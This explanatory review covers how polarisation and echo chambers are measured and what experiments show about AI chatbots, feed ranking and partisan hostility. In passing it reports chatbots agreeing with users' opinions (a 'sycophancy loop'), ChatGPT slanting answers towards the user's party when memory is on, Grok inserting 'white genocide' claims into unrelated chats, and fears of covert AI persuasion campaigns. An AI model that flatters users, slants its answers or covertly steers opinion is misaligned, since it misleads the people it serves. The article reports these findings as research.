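# AI and Partisan Echo Chambers: Whether AI Reduces Polarisation, and How to Test It

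## What echo chambers, polarisation and persuasion are, and how they are measured

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly encounter views and people from their own political side. Political polarisation is the division of a public into opposed camps. It can concern what people want from government, how they feel about each other, or what they believe the other camp wants. Many people fear that echo chambers on social media deepen polarisation. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might make it worse by confirming partisans in what they already think. They might also reduce it by presenting the other side's views, rewording angry posts or choosing which posts users see. Researchers have begun to test whether such uses make partisans less hostile.

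Most of this research comes from the United States, where two parties dominate. A person's in-party is the party they identify with, and the out-party is the opposing one. The findings and measures may not apply well to countries with many parties.

### Three meanings of "echo chamber"

Researchers use the term "echo chamber" to mean one-sided exposure, one-sided social ties or distrust of outside sources. Exposure is what reaches a person, and it is one-sided if, for example, their feed has nine articles from the left for every one from the right. Social ties are the people someone follows, befriends or replies to. One-sided exposure and one-sided ties often occur together, but a Democrat who follows only other Democrats may still see Republican views on television or in posts that friends share to mock them.

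Whether researchers find echo chambers depends partly on which meaning of the term they use. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 129 studies, of which 76 supported the existence of echo chambers on social media, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Studies of ties, which often use network data from the platforms, tended to find echo chambers, while studies of exposure tended not to, especially surveys that also asked about newspapers and television. Results can differ even within one study of a single platform, as in a study of Catalan parliamentary politics on Twitter where the network of relations split into separate communities but the network of retweets did not. A claim that a platform "is an echo chamber" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers measured.

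The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, uses "echo chamber" only for communities whose members trust each other far more than outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders. He uses "epistemic bubble" for cases where outside voices are merely missing. His main example of an echo chamber is the audience of the US talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media as a whole and told his listeners in advance why critics would disagree. Such listeners may hear plenty of opposing views and discount them all.

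Nguyen infers that bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Exposure to missing arguments can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber in his sense, because its members already expect hostile outsiders to make those arguments. His argument is conceptual and does not show how many real communities work this way, but it gives a reason to doubt that adding opposing posts to a feed will be enough where distrust is the problem.

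### The E-I index

Ties are the easiest of the three to count. A common measure is the E-I index (external minus internal), which Hanneman and Riddle, in *Introduction to social network methods*, credit to a 1988 paper by Krackhardt and Stern:

E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of ties or replies between parties, and I is the number within them. The index runs from −1, when all are within parties, to +1, when all are between them.

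Take an invented forum with 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans. In one week its members write 400 replies: 240 between Democrats, 60 between Republicans and 100 across parties. So E is 100, I is 300, and the forum scores (100 − 300) / 400 = −0.5. Analysts can also calculate the index for one party or one person. The Democrats score (100 − 240) / 340, or about −0.41, while the Republicans score (100 − 60) / 160 = +0.25. The forum is inward-looking as a whole, yet its Republicans have most of their exchanges with Democrats. (The total is lower than either party's score because each cross-party reply counts once for the forum but enters the scores of both parties.)

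Group size limits the values that the index can take. If the members of this forum replied to each other without regard to party, it would score close to zero, about −0.03. A forum of 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans whose members did the same would score about −0.64, because it has so few Republicans to reply to. In that forum, a score of −0.5 would mean more cross-party contact than chance would produce. Hanneman and Riddle therefore recommend comparing the real score with chance. A computer redistributes the ties at random thousands of times, keeping the groups and the overall density of ties fixed, and the analyst checks how often a result like the real one appears. The *EI* function in egor, a package for the statistical language R, instead replaces the raw counts with densities, the share of possible ties that exist.

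The proportion of ties that cross group lines is (1 + index) / 2. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model, and the platform's follower network scored −0.84 on average. A different way of ranking posts raised the score to −0.74, which means cross-group ties rose from about 8% to about 13% of the total. An insult across party lines raises the index as much as a word of thanks does, which is a limitation for research on hostility.

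### Three kinds of polarisation

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning neither warm nor cold. They then subtract the out-party rating from the in-party rating. According to the University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*, which uses the American National Election Studies, Americans' average warmth towards their own party hardly changed between 1978 and 2024 (70.7 and 70.1), while their warmth towards the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The gap therefore grew from about 23 points to about 50.

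Part of this comes from how people are surveyed. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) finds that people who fill in the questionnaire alone rate the other party some 6 to 8 points lower than people who speak to an interviewer, presumably because people soften their dislike in front of an interviewer. Among those interviewed, the average still fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024. The same article warns against reading "hatred" into a low number, since the question asks only about favourable and warm feelings. People may also have party leaders and activists in mind rather than their neighbours. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, argue that vague questions lead people to rate a stereotype of the other party's members, and so overstate hostility. The review *Measuring affective polarization*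 (2026) stresses that measurement choices that look harmless can change results substantially.

Issue polarisation is how far apart, or how extreme, people's positions on a policy are. For two groups, researchers usually measure the distance between their average positions. If Democrats average 30 and Republicans 72 on a 100-point scale of support for stricter border controls, the distance is 42. For one person, researchers can measure the distance from the scale's midpoint, so someone at 80 scores 30.

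Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used a variant of this in an experiment with 1,983 US adults. They scored movement towards the midpoint, and beyond it, as moderation. Under that rule, a move from 55 to 20 counts as 35 points of moderation, although 20 is much further from the middle than 55. Few people may move that far, but the example shows why readers should check how a study calculates polarisation.

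Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the two sides are, whatever the true distance. Kim and colleagues asked participants how strongly Democrats and Republicans would each agree with a statement, and took the difference between the two answers. Someone who places Democrats at 20 and Republicans at 85 scores 65.

Such beliefs can be badly wrong. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 500 partisans for their own views on environmentally friendly consumption and for their guesses about the other party's. The average Republican was moderately supportive, at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, but Democrats guessed that the average Republican was opposed. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were much more accurate.

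### When the thermometer gap falls

A gap between two ratings can shrink in two ways. Anna, an invented voter, rates her own party at 80 and the other at 20.

| Anna's ratings | In-party | Out-party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| She warms to the out-party | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| She cools towards the in-party | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| She warms to both | 90 | 30 | 60 |

A fall from 60 to 55 would undo between eight and nine years of growth in the American gap, at its average pace since 1978. The standard definition counts warming to the other party and cooling towards one's own equally as affective depolarisation, and both occur in practice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some participants talked with a chatbot that posed as a member of the other party and agreed with them. Their gap fell by 5.3 points compared with people whose chatbot posed as an agreeing member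 of their own party, mainly because they warmed to the other party. Among participants whose chatbot posed as a member of their own party but disagreed with them, the gap fell by 3.1 points, mostly because they cooled towards their own party.

The second result may be an improvement if the aim is to reduce blind loyalty, but not if the aim is to reduce hostility, because Anna at 75 and 20 dislikes her opponents exactly as much as before. She could also come to dislike them less without giving up her attachment to her own party. *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) notes a growing recognition among scholars that strong partisanship does not inevitably bring hostility to the other party. *Love, Loathing or Both* (Grünewald, Buntfuß and Leininger) argues that feelings towards the two sides are distinct concepts, which counts against merging them in one score.

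The last row of the table shows another problem with merging them: Anna has warmed to the out-party by ten points, but the gap has not changed. For a project that aims to reduce hostility, out-party warmth is the better main outcome, with in-party warmth reported beside it. It is also easier to use in Europe's multi-party systems, where, as *Affective polarization in Europe* points out, researchers must make many decisions about how to define and measure the gap.

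Warmer feelings towards the other party may not be progress. The parties' policies have moved further apart, and Good Authority's article calls cooler feelings towards the other side understandable and rational in those circumstances. A feeling thermometer cannot show whether people dislike a party out of prejudice or because of its policies.

### Persuasion is something else

Persuasion is a change in a person's opinion in the direction argued for. It can raise polarisation, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a chatbot argues for stricter border controls and moves a moderate from 55 to 90 on the scale of support for them. It has persuaded her to take a more extreme position. If it had instead argued someone down from 90 to 60, persuasion would have reduced issue polarisation.

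Suppose two opponents stand at 10 and 90. They talk about their children for half an hour, and each then rates the other's party at 35 instead of 20. Neither has changed an opinion, so there has been no persuasion and issue polarisation is the same, but affective polarisation has fallen. If one of them instead learns that the other party's average voter stands at 65, when she had guessed 85, perceived polarisation falls and nothing else need change. Trials have found that opinions and hostility can move separately, so evidence that AI changes people's opinions does not establish whether it makes them more or less hostile to the other party.

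### Experiments and the size of an effect

People who choose to talk with the other side probably differ from people who avoid it, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of talking with the effect of whatever led some people to talk. A randomised experiment assigns people to the intervention by chance, which makes the groups alike on average at the start. A later difference beyond what chance would produce can then be attributed to the intervention.

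For example, in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls about what a perfect day would look like. They randomly assigned which pairs learned that they supported different parties. The other pairs served as the placebo group because they had the same kind of partner and the same topic, but weren't told about the party difference.

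Studies of AI often use an active control, in which the comparison group chats with an AI about something neutral. Lira Luttges and colleagues randomly assigned Democrats to talk with a chatbot that played a Republican, debate cats and dogs with a chatbot, or play the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards, the group that talked with the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, the cats-and-dogs group at 17.0, and the Space Invaders group at 17.1. The last two groups' ratings were almost the same, which suggests that chatting with an AI does not in itself warm people to their opponents.

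Studies use different scales, so to compare effects, researchers often divide them by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The difference here is 12.2 points, and the SDs in the two chat groups were 22.3 and 19.8, or about 21 combined, so the effect is 12.2 / 21 = 0.58 SD. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the treated group would feel warmer than about 72% of the control group.

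SD effects are not always comparable, because researchers can divide by different things. In another study by the same team, which measured people before and after a chat and had no control group, warmth rose by 4.3 points and the reported effect was 0.37 SD. That implies a divisor of about 12, presumably the spread of individual changes. The same rise divided by 21 would be 0.2 SD.

Many people never receive what a trial offers them. In Santoro and Broockman's first study, 986 people entered the conversation room, but only 478 began a conversation. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to an intervention, whether or not the person received it. Suppose a forum offers an AI mediator to 1,000 randomly chosen members, and half of them use it. If the users warm to the out-party by 6 points and the others do not change, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points.

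It may be tempting to drop the members who ignored the offer and report 6. But the willing half may be friendlier or more curious to begin with, and the control group still contains its unwilling members, so the comparison would no longer be fair. The lower figure also tells the forum's owner what to expect from making the offer. (In a shared forum even this figure can mislead, since one member's treatment may affect another member's answers, a problem known as interference.)

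### Four ways AI can intervene

AI can act as a conversation partner, talking privately with one person at a time, as the chatbot that played a Republican did. Some researchers use such a chatbot as a research instrument rather than a remedy. Kim and colleagues did so because they could set its party and opinion separately, which is hard to do with human partners.

AI can also take part in a group discussion. An AI agent, a language model set up to act in a conversation or community, posts alongside the human members, perhaps to answer a factual question or to express a view that nobody in the group holds. Everyone in the thread can read its posts, so it may influence many people besides the one it answers.

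AI can act as an editor or mediator when people talk to each other. It might suggest calmer wording before someone sends a message, or draft a statement that both sides could accept.

In the last role, the AI ranks feeds. It decides which posts appear first but writes none itself. For example, it may favour bridging content, meaning posts that people on both political sides are likely to value. Users may not notice the change. A ranker alters exposure directly and may in time alter ties, whereas a private chatbot can correct a person's picture of the other party without changing their feed or friends.

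## Four views on what AI does to partisan division

Researchers and commentators hold four broad views on AI and partisan division. Some expect conversations with AI to reduce it. Others accept that these conversations have effects but think the effects fade too soon, or the conversations happen too rarely, to matter. A third group expects AI to make division worse, and a fourth thinks platforms need to change rather than their users. The views overlap, and at least one researcher has endorsed two of them.

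### AI conversation can reduce division

The case for AI conversation starts with partisans avoiding each other, even though decades of research suggest that friendly contact between groups reduces prejudice. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite phone-location data in which Thanksgiving dinners ended earlier when the guests came from both parties, and research in which liberals and conservatives gave up money to avoid hearing opposing opinions. This avoidance is partly a mistake, because people overestimate how unpleasant the other side will be, and they don't find that out if they never have the conversation. Organised meetings can help, but they take planning and trained facilitators.

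A chatbot is available at any hour, and its user has no one to offend or be judged by. Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that this matters most when the subject is politics. In Santoro and Broockman's research, strangers from opposite parties became less polarised after talking about a perfect day, but not after debating their disagreements. If fear of being judged is why political conversations between people go badly, a user without that fear can pay attention to what the other party thinks and why.

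If partisans imagine their opponents as more extreme than they are, a chatbot can break stereotypes without any special design, because an ordinary portrayal of a typical opponent will contradict what the user expected. The portrayal can even be somewhat wrong, as long as it is closer to the truth than the user's own picture. But a user who already has a fair picture of the other side has little to learn from a chatbot that exaggerates.

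Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. He argues that reforms of the electoral or education system are unlikely to win majority support, face-to-face meetings are hard to scale, and a video is the same for everyone who watches it. A chatbot can start from the user's position and choose arguments to suit it. Walter suggests that public bodies such as the Library of Congress could offer such a tool. His chatbot tried to move people towards the middle on a policy, so it targeted issue polarisation, whereas Lira Luttges and colleagues were mainly interested in hostility. The weakest part of his case is the claim that tailoring gives chatbots an advantage, because a fixed text did about as well as the chatbot in his second experiment.

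Some commentators expect ordinary assistants to have a moderating effect without anyone designing them for it. Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes media that drive people's pictures of reality apart from media that bring them together. The printing press did the former, by letting dissenters spread their ideas and readers compare contradictory texts. American television news did the latter when three networks with similar programmes had most of the audience. Matthews groups social media with the press and chatbots with television. Companies train their models on much the same text, and until a user supplies some context, a model behaves in much the same way for everyone. He quotes the philosopher Dan Williams: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." (LLMs are large language models.)

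Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds the commercial reason that AI companies build first for lawyers, bankers and other business customers who need accurate answers, while social media rewards engagement. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* argues that chatbots resemble radio and television, which favoured elites and experts. In an extract on The Living Library, he reports that chatbots on average steer hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when they have information about the user's politics.

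These commentators focus mostly on beliefs about the world rather than partisan hostility. Their argument also depends on who owns the chatbots. Matthews is reassured that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, contradicted conservatives on X about a fatal shooting by an immigration agent. But Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of Swedish political issues in which Grok was the exception, differing from the other models on migration, crime and gender. Matthews himself notes that when there are dozens of television channels, a channel benefits from being different. If partisans come to choose chatbots the way they choose channels, chatbots may stop bringing their views closer together.

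### The effects are too brief or too rare

Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, doubt that treating individuals can achieve much, because whatever made them hostile remains after the treatment ends. Someone may finish an exercise feeling warmer towards the other party, then go back to politicians and media that gain votes and viewers from outrage. Westwood says in Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) that "any individual-level effort to depolarize is up against a powerful, unending tide". The warmth should therefore fade, and in the team's review of 77 treatments it did so within two weeks. Repeating or combining treatments helped little. The researchers still value such treatments as a way to study the psychology of polarisation.

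Their argument covers treatments in general, from correcting misperceptions to having party leaders call for civility. It offers supporters of AI conversation some encouragement, because the team also reports that genuine dialogue is the most effective tool available but is hard to scale. Chatbots would solve that problem if talking to software works as well as talking to a person. Lira Luttges and colleagues accept that most of the warmth from one chat fades within a week. They hope repeated chats will help, but they have not yet tested this.

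Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) argue in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that chatbots are unlikely to change political views much, because people rarely discuss politics with them. To be persuaded, a person must receive a message and accept it. Experiments that pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot guarantee that they receive it, but everyday use does not. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were about elections or voting. A chatbot that raises politics uninvited may put users off. Users who raise it themselves are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. When the team had a chatbot argue covertly for eight weeks, opinions moved about a tenth as far as after one openly persuasive conversation.

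Velez and colleagues were responding to fears of manipulation, but their reasoning also counts against the hope that AI will reduce polarisation. A depolarising chatbot only works if people open it, and those who do may need it least. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest building short conversations into news apps and social media. This would reach more people but would not make the effect last longer. Reach and duration are separate problems, since an effect could last for years in only a few people, or fade overnight but be renewed daily in millions.

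### AI will deepen division

People who expect AI to deepen division point to agreement, personalisation and covert persuasion.

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, tested five chatbots and found that all of them tended to agree with opinions in the user's message. The term "echo chamber" is a stretch, since the user may be alone with the software, but hearing one's own opinion repeated is an extreme form of one-sided exposure. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* attributes this agreement to a commercial incentive, because reinforcing users' beliefs keeps them coming back. The article borrows the term "sycophancy loop" from the Collective Intelligence Project to describe a cycle in which the user states a belief, the assistant affirms it, and the user returns more certain. Yet in the Project's survey of people in 70 countries,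 77% wished that AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections, so the article blames the design of chatbots more than the wishes of their users.

An assistant can also slant its answers without flattering anyone. If it remembers a user's job or earlier complaints, it may emphasise whatever seems to fit. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when its memory was on. The slant seemed to lie in emphasis, and hardly any answers told people how to vote, so users would struggle to notice it. Two neighbours could ask the same question and get different accounts. That would weaken Matthews's argument, which relies on everyone getting much the same answer.

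Covert persuasion requires someone who wants to steer opinion. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the common fear that a company could change a chatbot's instructions and so influence what millions of people believe, perhaps far less visibly than in Grok's case. Walter warns that partisan actors or foreign adversaries could use the techniques he tested for their own ends. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the researcher Robb Willer warns that foreign or domestic actors could also flood social media with artificial agents to drive Americans further apart. Such agents do not have to wait for a user to bring up politics, so the argument that users rarely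 do so applies less to them.

Covert persuasion does not always divide people. An AI system's owner who pushes every user in the same direction may shift the whole public without changing the distance between the parties. Covert persuasion widens that distance only if it pushes the two sides in opposite directions or makes them angrier with each other, as in Willer's example. An assistant that agrees with everyone could also push them apart without anyone intending it.

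### The platform has to change

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, propose changing which posts platforms' ranking algorithms favour. These algorithms predict which posts will get clicks, comments and viewing time, and put those first. Sensational, moralising and insulting posts tend to rank well, as do attacks on the other side, so critics worry that the algorithms favour divisive material even though nobody set out to promote it. In most of the proposed versions, a language model or similar classifier identifies certain kinds of post, such as bridging content, and the feed gives them more space. Stray and colleagues prefer adding good material to removing bad, partly because most users rarely see misinformation.

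A new feed ranking reaches people who would never open a depolarising chatbot, and it continues to affect them for as long as the platform keeps it. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* contrasts this with one-off treatments, whose effects wear off. The team's six-month trial reduced affective polarisation by only about 0.03 SD, but they expect a larger reduction if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone. The trial could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Users who become less polarised should also share less polarising material with their friends, and journalists and politicians may change what they write once different posts succeed. A trial that changes the feeds of scattered individuals cannot show whether these last two effects would occur, because they depend on many people getting the new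 ranking at once.

Platforms would also have to want the change. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested a different change, but the trade-off it found is unwelcome to a company that sells advertising. Stray and colleagues reply that the two aims need not conflict, because time spent in their trial fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

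Larooij and Törnberg doubt that modest changes of this kind are enough. Users of their simulated platform can only post, repost and follow each other, yet they still sort themselves by party. The researchers suspect a loop in which reposts make an author visible, which attracts followers, who then see and repost more from that author. Toxic content "also shapes the network structures that are formed", Törnberg said in an interview quoted by Tangermann (2025) in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*. The basic version of the platform used a simple ranking rule that filled half of each timeline with popular posts by strangers. When the researchers showed those posts in chronological order instead, users were as divided by party as before, and the more partisan ones gained influence. The researchers tested each change in a more extreme form than a company would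 probably adopt, and concluded that real reform may require rethinking how platforms work.

However, their users are language models, and they measured ties and attention rather than hostility. A new ranking could make people less hostile to the other side even if they keep following their own.

Focusing on platforms may also be a mistake. *Why Depolarization is Hard* calls for attention to political elites' behaviour and to structural incentives. *The Structural Turn in Polarization Research* reports that, across twelve wealthy democracies, affective polarisation rises and falls with polarisation among politicians but not with internet penetration. Internet penetration is a crude measure because it does not capture how feeds rank posts. But the paper also presents a model in which polarisation persists after its causes have gone. If the model is right, fixing feeds might not reverse polarisation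 even if feeds had caused it.

### Which views can be true together

Yphtach Lelkes co-wrote both *Why Depolarization is Hard* and the paper by Stray and colleagues. The two are consistent, because someone who thinks that brief treatments fade has good reason to look for a change that stays in place.

Hopes and fears about chatbots are also compatible, since whether a chatbot reduces or deepens division may depend on its design. Tech and Social Cohesion criticises commercial chatbots for agreeing with their users, but welcomes an experiment in which a chatbot that disagreed politely and listened well reduced polarisation. Lira Luttges and colleagues acknowledge that a slanted model could reinforce stereotypes. They could all accept that AI can do either, and disagree only about which kind of chatbot people will use.

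The sharpest conflict is between commentators who expect assistants to moderate their users and critics who expect assistants to mirror them, but even these two groups could both be right. Suppose a voter scores 85 on a 100-point scale of support for stricter border controls. An assistant's answers average 45 on that scale when it has no information about her and 50 once it has learned her politics. An audit that compares the two sets of answers will find mirroring, because the answers moved towards her view. But 50 is still far more moderate than 85, so a study that compares the answers with her own opinion will find that the assistant pulls her towards the centre.

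Whether anyone should try to depolarise a community is partly a question of values. The factual disputes are these:

1. **Does one-sided exposure cause hostility?** If partisans dislike each other for other reasons, more balanced feeds will achieve little.
2. **How strongly does AI persuade?** Walter's proposal and the fear of covert campaigns both require it to change opinions substantially.
3. **Does persuasion reduce hostility?** A chatbot might bring people closer on immigration and leave them disliking each other as much as before.
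4. **Do the effects last, and do they occur in ordinary use?** If not, there is less to hope for from chatbots, and also less to fear.
5. **Does changing feeds and group discussions do better than talking to people one at a time?** Stray and colleagues expect so, while Larooij and Törnberg doubt that modest changes suffice.
6. **Do assistants mirror their users' politics?** The answer has to specify whether the comparison is with the assistant's usual answers or with the user's own views.

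## Whether one-sided feeds make partisans hostile

Many plans for using AI against polarisation assume that partisans dislike each other partly because they rarely see the other side's views. If so, showing them more of those views, or less from their own side, should make them less hostile. Five large US experiments tested versions of this idea without language models, by changing what people saw on Twitter (now X), Facebook or Instagram. The four that reported on hostility found small effects or none.

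### Adding posts from the other side

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week in October 2017. A week later, the researchers offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot, an automated account, for a month. Participants knew that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not that these would come from politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups on the other side. The researchers paid them up to $18 more for weekly surveys that checked whether they had read the posts.

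Republicans who received the offer ended the month 0.12 points (0.11 SD) more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance. The Republican result is a backfire effect, in which exposure to opposing views pushes people further from them.

The paper also gives a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every question about the bot's posts correctly, but there were only 53 of them. The estimate is calculated as if the whole group's change came from them, although people who read only some of the posts may have changed too.

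The scale measured opinions on policy, so the result does not show that Republicans came to dislike Democrats more. Bail and colleagues also could not establish why Republicans' opinions shifted. The bot's opposing arguments may have annoyed them, but the bot also showed them more politics in general, and more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities. It retweeted only prominent political voices, who are more polarised than ordinary voters.

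Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a lighter intervention. He recruited US Facebook users through advertisements in early 2018, and 37,494 completed his first survey. At the end of the survey, he randomly offered some of them subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and others subscriptions to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, while a control group received no offer. About half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, though Levy did not pay them to do so. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

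About two months later, 17,635 people answered a final survey. Affective polarisation was 0.03 SD lower among people who had been offered the other side's outlets than among people offered their own side's. This is an intention-to-treat effect. Levy estimates an effect of 0.06 SD for people who subscribed because of the offer. On the feeling thermometer, the offer narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 0.58 points out of 100. Most of the improvement came from better attitudes to the other party rather than worse attitudes to one's own.

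Political opinions hardly changed, and Levy found no sign of a backfire effect. He suggests that people learned the other side's reasons without being convinced by them. This explanation fits the survey results, where answers changed most on how difficult people found it to see things from each party's point of view. He found no strong evidence that people had learned new facts or now thought the other party less extreme.

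Levy's comparison with the control group is less reliable because people in that group were more likely to finish the study. After adjusting for this, he could not rule out that the opposing outlets had no effect on hostility. He has stronger evidence that opposing outlets leave people slightly less hostile than friendly outlets do.

Levy offers some reasons why his participants did not react like the Republicans on Twitter. Politicians and campaigners probably upset their opponents more than news outlets do. Bail and colleagues also paid people to keep following the bot and asked them to turn off Twitter's ranking algorithm so that they would see the bot's posts. Levy "didn't force anyone to read anything", as he put it in the American Economic Association's article *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021), so a conservative who found MSNBC infuriating could decline the offer or scroll past.

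### Removing posts from one's own side

During the 2020 US election, Facebook's owner, Meta, let academics change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, says in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor the findings.

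*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) began by measuring how one-sided Facebook was. For the median US user, 50.4% of what they saw came from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7% came from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of what they saw from their own side.

The researchers then ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 users. For half of them, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed, which cut the share of such posts from 53.7% to 36.2%. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. The estimated effect on affective polarisation was within 0.03 SD of zero. The team also found no effects in the subgroups they checked, such as people with the most one-sided feeds.

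This experiment removed more posts from people's own side than it added from the other. The share of posts from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, which is roughly 16 more posts a day. Politics made up about 7% of what the median user saw, so perhaps one of those 16 posts was political. The result is good evidence that reducing like-minded posts for three months does little, but weaker evidence about the effect of hearing the other side's case.

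*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), from the same project, reports an experiment that replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. On Facebook these users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and on both platforms they saw more political content. Yet neither issue polarisation nor affective polarisation changed significantly in three months. The new feed also made people spend much less time on the platforms, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a less one-sided feed.

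### Switching an algorithm on

Turning off an algorithm may not undo its effects if people already follow the accounts it recommended. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of their participants already used the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

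People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy priorities and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

X's algorithm gave conservative posts more space, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after a return to chronological order. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. This may be why turning an algorithm off does so little. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that the researchers could not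 measure.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation. The experiment did not cleanly test echo chambers, because the algorithm promoted conservative posts to both sides. Democrats still saw few of them, though. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in their ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change in exposure | Duration | Affective polarisation | Opinions |
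|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 opposing retweets a day | 1 month | Not the outcome | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative |
| Levy | Up to 4 opposing news outlets instead of friendly ones | 2 months | 0.03 SD lower | No clear change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |
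| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | No clear change | 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on |

The treatments varied in strength. A Twitter user who followed the bot received 24 political messages a day from the other side, many times more than the Facebook users in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues. Levy estimated that if people's Facebook feeds had contained equal amounts of news from both sides, the thermometer gap would have been 3.94 points smaller. That is several times the effect of his actual offer, but small beside an American gap of about 50 points. If their feeds had instead matched the mix of news sites they visited by other routes, the gap would have shrunk by less than one point. Both estimates are rough, partly because people might respond to a different feed by moving to another platform.

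Cunningham (2023) argues that the Meta experiments were too small to test whether social media has polarised the United States. Participants had been treated for only about six weeks on average when they answered the survey, and their friends and families kept their usual feeds. Facebook had also already cut back the partisan content in circulation. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. The experiments cannot rule out an effect of up to about 0.03 SD, which would then correspond to a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. That would be about a quarter to a half of the growth in US affective polarisation over 40 years, which is about 1.1 SD.

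Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause. American polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Polarisation has not risen consistently in other countries that have social media. Cable television and talk radio also carry plenty of partisan content. Although these comparisons are not randomised, they cover decades, which no experiment on feeds has done.

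### Conflict with opponents rather than isolation from them

A rival explanation is that the trouble with social media is conflict rather than isolation. Partisans do encounter the other side online, but often through its insults, its outrageous statements, and clips that their own side shares to mock it. Someone with such a feed already sees a lot of the other side and dislikes what she sees, so seeing more of it would not make her friendlier.

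Some evidence supports this account. Attacks on the other side tend to rank well in feeds. In a study that Stray and colleagues cite, the political tweets that Twitter recommended tended to leave users angry or sad. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much partisan animosity people saw on X. In ten days, this shifted participants' feelings by about 2 points on the thermometer.

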